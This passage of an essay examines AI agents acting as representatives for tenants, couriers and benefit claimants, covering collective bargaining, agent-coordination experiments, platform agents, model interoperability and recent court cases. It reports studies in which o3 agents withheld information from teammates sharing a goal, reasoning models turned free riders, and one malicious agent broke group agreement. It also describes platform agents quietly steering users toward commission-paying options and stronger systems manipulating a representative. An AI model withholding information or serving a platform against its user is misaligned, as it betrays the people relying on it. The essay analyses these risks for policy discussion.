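The tenants also have different interests. Those who plan to leave in the spring would take a quick settlement, while families who expect to stay for years would rather hold out for a ruling. Tenants may also keep information from one another, whereas the landlord already has all 4,000 files. If the group charges members according to how much they stand to gain, each has a reason to understate it. Some won't want to reveal that they are behind on the rent.

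Competition law is another obstacle, because it can treat people who agree on terms as a cartel. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that people who produce information, such as writers and artists, bargain collectively with AI companies. It warns that fear of antitrust suits may keep them from organising, and asks regulators to state publicly that such groups are legal. Competition law is also harder to apply to AI agents. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) points out that AI pricing agents can arrive at inflated prices on their own, and that it may be impossible to attribute intent to them in the traditional sense. A strict ban on coordination between agents would help protect tenants from the kind of collusion alleged in the RealPage case. But it could also outlaw a tenants' group, even though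 a single landlord can coordinate 4,000 leases without an agreement with anyone else.

### Promises that bind only if others join

Representatives could deal with some of these problems through conditional commitments. Each tenant's representative might promise $10 towards the lawsuit if at least 3,000 tenants sign by Friday, and nothing otherwise. No tenant then risks paying for a lawsuit that never happens, and software can collect the promises in minutes.

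This doesn't end free riding, because a tenant who expects 3,200 others to sign can keep her $10 and still benefit. The group could require all 4,000 signatures, which would make each one decisive. But even if every tenant had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of signing, all 4,000 would sign only about 2 per cent of the time. The commenter on Greenblatt's post who saw no good time for representatives to arrive similarly doubts any plan that needs everyone to choose correctly, because some people will always be distracted or confused. The group would probably do better to limit the benefit to members, for example by demanding that the landlord refund the fee only to those who signed.

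The landlord can also offer side deals. Suppose all 4,000 tenants sign, and the landlord offers $300 to anyone who withdraws before Friday. That is more than the $230 each would gain in a year by winning. Once 1,001 have accepted, the group falls below its threshold, and the landlord has spent $300,300 to keep a fee worth $960,000 a year.

To prevent this, the promise could forbid members from accepting separate offers until the lawsuit ends. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites the economist Thomas Schelling's insight that people can gain an advantage by letting someone with different incentives bargain for them. It adds that people can, in principle, choose an AI agent's preferences quite flexibly. A tenant could hand the dispute to an agent that gives no weight to side payments, and a landlord who knew this would have no reason to offer any. But the agent would have to stick to her original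 instruction even if she later wanted the $300.

### How AI agents behave in groups

Experiments don't yet support the commenter's confidence that AI agents coordinate much better than people. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) notes that earlier research on language models in strategic games focused on two-player games and rarely examined coalitions. The available studies mostly test parts of the problem, such as whether agents contribute their share or can reach any agreement.

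*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a problem much like paying for the lawsuit. Six players started with 40 units each and could contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, everyone risked losing whatever they had kept. When that risk is at least 50 per cent, the game has two kinds of equilibrium, one in which nobody contributes and one in which the group reaches exactly 120.

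Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share whenever there was any risk, which is promising for a tenants' group, but four of the five also paid when there was no risk and paying was a waste. When their partners followed fixed rules that made every contribution a loss, none of the models consistently kept its money. Their generosity seems to have been more a habit than a response to the situation, so a less generous player could exploit it. In mixed groups, one agent that stopped paying in the last round often caused the whole group to fail.

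People might also switch to representatives that pay less, since within any group, whoever paid less earned more. Huynh and colleagues simulated what would happen if players copied more successful ones. In a population of six, this favoured the model that paid least, and groups succeeded less often. In a larger population that mixed at random, it favoured a model that paid exactly its fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models that reason step by step tend to become free riders, so representatives that reason more about their principals' interests could cooperate less.

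Some agents fail to cooperate even when they would lose nothing by it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model exchange information they needed for their tasks. They told every agent to maximize the group's revenue, and agents lost nothing by sharing. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 79 per cent. The o3 agents could do the work, since they reached 95 per cent when software automatically answered their requests for information, but they often withheld information when they had to answer requests themselves.

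This result counts against Kulveit as well, because those agents had a common goal, like a company's agents. But a company can test several models and use the most cooperative one, while a tenants' group has to work with whatever representatives its members bring. A company can also give a small bonus for sharing information, which helped the models that had withheld it.

Agreement also tends to get harder as groups grow. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked AI agents to agree on a number when none of them had a preference. Groups of four succeeded 47 per cent of the time, and groups of 16 only 33 per cent. However, the two models tested were both small, and the larger one succeeded 67 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the smaller one.

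*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) found that stronger models can agree in much larger groups. Agents that saw everyone else's choice between two equally good options reached consensus in groups of up to about 30 with Llama 3 70B, 80 with GPT-4o and 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. The limit for informal human groups is around 200. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), reanalysing these results, attributes the limit on the size of AI groups to how well a model perceives the majority. These findings suggest that thousands of good representatives could at least pick a date for a rent strike, but neither task tested whether agents could decide who would bear the burden.

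In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) gave agents conflicting interests. Three representatives, each for a different group, voted on a single offer chosen by one of them. If it failed, each group kept a fallback payoff. In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. The second representative asked for a plan that would pay 51, 58 and 60. The first offered 77, 33 and 71 instead, the second voted no, and every group got its fallback.

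The voting rule made a large difference when the interests of the three groups conflicted. Majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, all at some group's expense, while unanimity passed only two, both of which benefited everyone. In later games under unanimity, Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, and agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 to 31 out of 60. A random choice would have put such a plan to the vote about half the time, so showing the count mostly offset the proposer's greed. Still, the fix is very easy to apply. A tenants' group could have ordinary software work out who gains from each proposal before anyone votes, as long as the members report their interests honestly.

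### The DoorDash couriers

Thousands of people have already pooled individual claims without AI representatives. Couriers for DoorDash, an American delivery company, had to accept a contract that sent all disputes to private arbitration and stopped them from suing as a group. For each case filed, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) charged the courier $300 and the company $1,900. In August and September 2019, the couriers' lawyers filed 6,250 separate cases, claiming that DoorDash had misclassified the couriers as independent contractors. DoorDash refused to pay its share of the fees, nearly $12 million, and the AAA closed the cases.

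In February 2020, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered DoorDash to begin arbitration with 5,010 couriers in *Abernathy v. DoorDash*. Courthouse News put the company's fees at $9.5 million. Alsup denied the same order to another 869 couriers because their statements didn't show that they had accepted the contract. An AI representative with good records might have supplied that proof.

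The couriers' leverage came from a fee that DoorDash had agreed to pay, apparently without expecting many people to file, so they didn't have to out-think the company. By pooling their claims, they turned a right worth little to each courier into a large bill for the company.

DoorDash tried to split the group. It asked the court to wait for a settlement that other couriers had negotiated in a separate class action, although its own contract barred such actions. Alsup called this hypocrisy, the Los Angeles Times (2020) reported. Couriers who accepted the settlement would give up their arbitration claims, and anyone who wanted to opt out had to sign personally in ink. DoorDash also made couriers click through a new contract before they could sign in to work, although they could opt out of its arbitration terms. The new contract named a different arbitration body, which had drafted its rules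 for mass claims with comments from DoorDash's lawyers.

Other companies have since rewritten their contracts. According to Weil's *Litigation Trends 2025* (2025), some moved to arbitration bodies that split the fees or make the loser pay. Others, including OpenAI, require "batching", in which a few test cases settle the issues that many claims share. Courts have allowed some of these changes but not others. According to *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment*, the Ninth Circuit found the rules that Ticketmaster had chosen unconscionable, and the Supreme Court left that decision in place. But the law firm Troutman (2026) cites more recent rulings that rejected similar challenges to the rules of the AAA and another large arbitration provider.

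The American Arbitration Association received about 280,000 individual claims in mass cases in 2024 and just under 105,000 in 2025, according to its *Mass Arbitration in Transition*. The new contracts may not explain the fall, since Bracewell (2026) reports that more than 100,000 of the 2024 claims came from gaming.

AI representatives would make mass arbitration much cheaper to organise, but they could also overwhelm the system. Mondaq's *Mass Arbitration* counts about 8,000 AAA arbitrators, so one filing of 100,000 claims would give each one more than 12 cases. Companies also complain of abuse. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Mass Arbitration Shakedown* (2023), which takes the business side, describes claims filed in the names of people who don't exist and lawyers who never told their clients about settlement offers. Representatives could check that each claimant is real, but dishonest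 organisers could also use AI to invent fake ones. A group that refuses separate settlement offers needs its members' consent in advance, because otherwise its agent would be refusing offers without regard for their wishes.

### Billions of single-minded advocates

Another commenter on Greenblatt's post worries instead that representatives would fight too hard. The commenter predicts "vast coordination problems" that would rapidly lead to war if each representative served a single person to the exclusion of everyone else. People would need a way to reach a social compact at least as effective as the ones they have now. The commenter adds that 2 to 4 per cent of people are sociopathic, and that their representatives would probably be much less considerate than most.

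A selfish representative usually has good reason to settle, though. If two neighbours would each spend $2,000 on a lawsuit over a $500 fence, almost any compromise is better for both, even if they hate each other. In Ali's later games, each representative had instructions to get the most for its own group. In the final experiment, voters still approved all 37 offers that helped everyone. The other 83 failed because the group that would have lost voted no. Those failures led to deadlock, but the agents had no way to attack one another.

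Cheap representatives could still increase conflict. Suppose a town has 1,000 disputes a year and people settle 95 per cent of them, leaving 50 for the courts. If representatives made complaining so easy that the town had 10,000 disputes, 100 would reach the courts even with 99 per cent settled.

The commenter's point about sociopaths is stronger. Berdoz and colleagues found that one malicious agent among eight honest ones made agreement collapse, mostly through delay. In a complex of 4,000 tenants, 2 to 4 per cent is 80 to 160 people, and a unanimity rule would give each of them a veto. Majority rule takes the veto away, but in Ali's experiment it let two groups gain at the expense of the third. Democracies handle this by combining majority votes with rights that a majority can't easily remove, and groups of AI representatives would probably need something similar.

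War is different because the danger depends heavily on who has weapons. Greenblatt says his proposal would need extra restrictions to prevent misuse such as making bioweapons. Most people's representatives could take a deadlock to a judge, but governments often have no court above them that can enforce a ruling. If two governments publicly commit not to back down, clever representatives may not be able to resolve the deadlock.

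## Whether the representative stays loyal and the other side must deal with it

A landlord that can't out-argue a tenant's AI representative might still get its way by influencing the company that runs the representative, talking the representative or the tenant into giving in, or refusing to deal with software. A ministry can do all of this too, and it has more ways to put pressure on the company.

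### Platform agents and agent advocates

Suppose two flats suit a tenant equally well. One costs $2,300 a month and the other $2,350, but only the second landlord pays a commission to the company that runs her AI agent. If the agent recommends the second flat and she takes it, she pays an extra $600 over the year. (The figures in this section's examples are invented.) She could have seen both flats on an ordinary listings site, but when an agent does the searching, she may never learn that the cheaper one existed. People in Project Deal who had weaker agents didn't seem to notice, so she probably wouldn't notice a slightly disloyal one.

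In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar ask three things about any intermediary between two parties: whether it acts for one party or mediates between both, whose interests it advances, and how much it controls what the parties can do. A good lawyer acts for one client and advances that client's interests. Today's platforms mediate between both parties, take a cut and set the rules. eBay, for instance, stops users from sharing contact details to keep them from trading elsewhere. A platform agent would combine that position with the ability to act on the user's behalf, while an agent advocate would serve only the user.

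Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar expect platform agents to arrive first. The big platforms already have the users, the data to train on and billions of dollars of AI investment to recover. Their agents would also be hard to leave, because an agent that has spent years learning a person's habits serves her better than a new one can. The techniques that developers use to control a model's behavior could prevent users from breaking a platform's rules. Choosing an advocate at the start doesn't guarantee that it will stay loyal. They concede that a company that begins by serving users may later decide to build a platform agent.

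### Letting outsiders retrain the best models

Greenblatt's remedy is another of his top three proposals in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, which he calls mandatory interoperability. He wants the spread of power that comes with open-weight models, but thinks it would be hard, and very dangerous, to force companies to publish the weights of highly capable ones. His alternative would work roughly like this:

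1. A law or an industry norm requires AI companies to let outsiders customise their models and align them differently. Written instructions to the model would not be enough. Outsiders would get tools to adjust all of its weights, choose how training scores each piece of its output, and attach extra components.
2. Independent inspectors check that the company hasn't tampered with these tools. Perhaps more robustly, the company hands its weights to several secure third parties, which run the tools themselves.
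3. Many services compete to sell differently trained versions of the model, partly on how well each one is aligned to its user.
4. The company sells access as a commodity, without terms of service that give it much control. It still enforces a shared standard against misuse such as making bioweapons. At a minimum, its terms and its process for banning users have to be transparent.

Greenblatt thinks AI companies could earn about as much as before. He compares the idea to Chromium, the open-source software that several competing browsers are built on, and to rules that separate the parts of a telephone or power company.

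Under this scheme, a tenants' union could train a representative from the same model that a landlord rents. The model's maker could no longer decide alone whose side the representative takes, though retraining might fail to remove a bias the maker had hidden in the original.

One commenter on the post objected that closed AI concentrates power in two ways, through the companies' profits and through their access to more advanced AI than the public has. The commenter thought open models solve the first problem, but access to retraining solves neither, because models are already trained to be helpful and most people could include nearly all their personal data in the conversation. Another commenter replied that competition among retraining services might at least push prices down.

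The objection seems right about the cognition gap. A tenant who can retrain a model still has to pay for every hour it runs, and the company can still keep its newest model to itself. Greenblatt relies on more frequent releases to narrow that difference. Interoperability does give the tenant a better chance of having a loyal representative. If she distrusts an AI company today, she must either use the company's own version of its best model anyway or settle for an open model that is some months behind. Greenblatt's rule would spare her that choice. But a government could still pressure the handful of secure hosts more easily than it could pressure thousands of people with their own computers.

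### Running the representative at home

If the representative runs on the tenant's own computer, no company can quietly retrain it or cut it off, and a ministry that wanted to change it would have to get access to that computer. The main drawback is that the representative may be less capable than the landlord's. A good home computer can run a model about as capable as the previous year's best, while a landlord can rent the current best. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar wrote in 2025 that on-device models would probably be unable to power good advocates for some time, so they called for public models and affordable computing power for the public.

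She also needs someone to publish a suitable model. Kapoor and his co-authors doubt that Meta or Google would welcome agents that use the companies' own models to draw revenue away from their platforms, and expect the licences to forbid it. Chinese developers also publish strong models, but they must follow their government's rules. Users can get round the resulting censorship for now, but that may change.

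*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which the user owns an agent that runs on her device and gets help from the cloud, sharing only what the task requires. The tenant's phone could ask a cloud model what a repair clause usually means without revealing that she is behind on the rent. But the difficult thinking would again happen on somebody else's computer. The paper also argues for the design more than it tests it, and it comes partly from researchers at Huawei, which sells phones.

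Confidential computing makes it safer for a person to run her representative on somebody else's computer. The chip keeps the model and her data encrypted in memory, so the operator of the data centre can't read them. It also produces a signed record of the software it has loaded. Her phone can check this record before sending anything, which should reveal a secret change to her representative. She has to pay somewhat more and trust the chip's maker, and security researchers have broken protections of this kind before. The operator can also still raise the price or switch the computer off.

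### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to drop contract limits that barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded on 24 February that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" within three days. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared its products a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered their removal within 180 days.

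Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so the company had to win two cases. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation as unlawful and as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive but held that this law didn't require one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency.

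Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed similar rulings before. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse.

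This dispute was about the Pentagon's own use of Claude, not anyone's personal representative, and Anthropic was able to refuse. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government. But a government that buys a lot of AI can influence a provider without giving it orders about representatives. Suppose a company earns $200 million a year from government contracts and $5 million from agents that help people appeal benefit decisions. If officials hint that they find the appeals annoying, the company has a financial reason to make those agents less persistent.

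The D.C. Circuit majority found that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain the Pentagon's operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). An ordinary user, such as a tenant, has at least as much reason as the Pentagon to worry about whose limits are built into the model she uses, and she can't negotiate the contract.

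### Talking a representative round

Kulveit fears a future in which the government's many strong models persuade a representative, so nobody has to tamper with it. Their chance of success depends partly on how often they can try. Suppose each message has a one per cent chance of misleading a representative, independent of the others. Then 100 messages have a 63 per cent chance of misleading it at least once, and an AI system could write that many in a few minutes.

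The negotiation experiments give this fear some support, since many buyers' agents revealed their budgets when the seller asked. But the experiments don't show how often a far stronger system would succeed if it were devoted entirely to changing a representative's mind. Prompt injection is a further danger.

A representative should also accept sound arguments from the other side. If the ministry's system points out that a claimant has misread a rule, her representative should tell her. But it is hard to distinguish a sound argument from one that only looks sound, especially when the argument concerns something no calculation can check.

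Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar would put some of the protection outside the representative. Agents would deal with each other through the clearinghouses described earlier, probably on independent, secure servers like those that handle online payments. An agent's credentials could certify that it owes a duty of loyalty to its user, and other agents might look for malicious ones and intercept them. The three don't expect clearinghouses to become platforms, because each would do only one job. But a clearinghouse would need very capable AI to recognise a subtle deception by a system stronger than the tenant's agent.

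A cheaper defence is to limit what the representative can concede. A claimant could let her representative send evidence to the ministry but not withdraw an appeal. She could also require two models from different companies to approve any agreement. If a landlord's system could mislead each model a tenth of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, it would mislead both one time in a hundred. Their mistakes would probably be somewhat related, though, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

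### Persuading the person directly

If a representative can't concede anything without its principal's approval, the other side has more reason to try to persuade the principal directly, and AI is already good at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. People may give up a donation more easily than their home or their right to appeal, and the comparison with canvassers doesn't measure how much a loyal adviser would help the person being persuaded. Still, a landlord who once had to pay someone to knock on 4,000 doors could now use AI to hold a different conversation with every tenant at once.

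An agent that the tenant already trusts might be the most effective persuader. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar point out that today's targeted advertising can influence a large population slightly while hardly affecting most individuals, as its low click rates suggest. An agent run by a platform would know the tenant more as a close friend does, so it could mention a landlord's offer on the evening she was most tired of looking, or express mild disapproval when she wanted to complain.

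An agent advocate could protect the tenant by reading websites and messages for her and passing on the content without the tracking or advertising. It would then largely decide what she saw, so it would matter even more who controlled it. One commenter on Greenblatt's post suggests watermarks on AI output and stronger proof of human identity. With these, the tenant could tell that a friendly caller was a machine, but not that its advice was bad. Time to reconsider may help more when a decision can be undone, as a vote can't be. For example, a customer with a right to cancel can ask her representative about a purchase the next morning.

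### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Even a loyal and stubborn representative is useless if nobody will deal with it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Amazon alleged that the agent's requests resembled ordinary browsing, broke its terms of service and continued after several demands to stop, according to Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026). Amazon also said the agent put customers' private data at risk. Perplexity replied that Amazon objected because agents don't look at advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

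A federal judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and issued an injunction, which never took effect because Perplexity appealed. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned it. The judges held that Amazon would probably lose its claims under the computer hacking laws because the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). They regarded the agent as the user's tool and wrote that the ban "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

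This was the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents may use a platform for their users, and it helps anyone who wants a representative. But the ruling is narrow, because the judges relied partly on Perplexity's agent working through the user's own device. An agent that connected from its company's servers might fare worse. Mondaq adds that a retailer can still sue over a breach of its terms, and advises retailers to prohibit agents explicitly and improve how they detect them.

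The ruling didn't require Amazon to serve anyone's agent. According to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, by 21 September Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse from its store and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that on 1 December a federal judge narrowed the new complaint but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

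Websites can also penalize users for sending an agent. Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race in which websites try to detect agents and developers try to disguise them. The head of product at the social network X threatened to ban any user who experimented with one kind of automated access. A tenant who could report a leak only through her landlord's app could hardly risk losing her account.

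### A right to act through an agent

Pattison and colleagues argue that people who are entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. They reason that someone who acts with another person's authority exercises that person's right and doesn't need a separate one. A platform may have grounds to stop a customer from lending her account to a friend, because the friend might otherwise have paid for one. An AI agent would never have been a customer, so the platform loses no sale.

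In return, they would have agents identify themselves and act only within the authority their users have given them. Platforms would disclose which agents they block and why. They could restrict agents only as far as needed to address a real risk, such as fraud or overloaded servers, and not to keep customers away from competitors. The cost to platforms is a serious objection, because some of them told the researchers that an agent can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person with the same query.

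American law has no general right of this kind. Pattison and colleagues think the Federal Trade Commission could act against a platform that claimed to be open while secretly blocking agents, but competition law rarely makes a company help its rivals. They would prefer legislation, and say their proposals are close to the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner released as a discussion draft in June 2026. EU payments law already gives people with online bank accounts the right to pay through a licensed third party, and their bank can't refuse just because it would rather deal with them directly.

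Even a broad right like this would only ensure that the representative is heard. A landlord who had to accept messages from a tenant's representative could still answer each one by repeating the advertised rent. The right would be worth most where the landlord already owes the tenant something, such as a repair or the return of a deposit. The representative could then deliver the demand and keep proof that the landlord had received it.

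### When a ministry refuses

A benefit claimant whose agent is refused can't try another ministry the way a shopper can try another store. The ministry might accept forms only from the claimant herself, or require an interview in person. There can be good reasons for this, since criminals could use AI to file thousands of false claims. The commenter who proposed proof of identity would hold interviews and votes in the physical world to make sure participants are human. But a claimant might then have to answer questions without her representative, from an official whose AI had prepared the case.

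Due process limits what the ministry can do next. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, and must let them bring a lawyer if they have one. A ministry under that rule can refuse to talk to software, but it must still give the claimant its reasons and consider her answer. Her representative can study the reasons and draft the answer at home. A landlord that turns down an applicant's offer usually doesn't have to give reasons or consider a reply.

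The protection has gaps. The right to bring a lawyer does not include a right to bring an AI agent. The Supreme Court decided in 1976 that officials could stop disability payments before holding the full hearing, and a claimant might lose her flat while she waits. Officials may also skip the procedure altogether. According to Mondaq, the Pentagon did not follow steps that the law required before it excluded Anthropic, but the appeals court called this a harmless error. If a court took the same view of a skipped benefit hearing, the claimant would have to show that a hearing could have changed the decision. Her representative could help by keeping the payslips and letters she would have brought.
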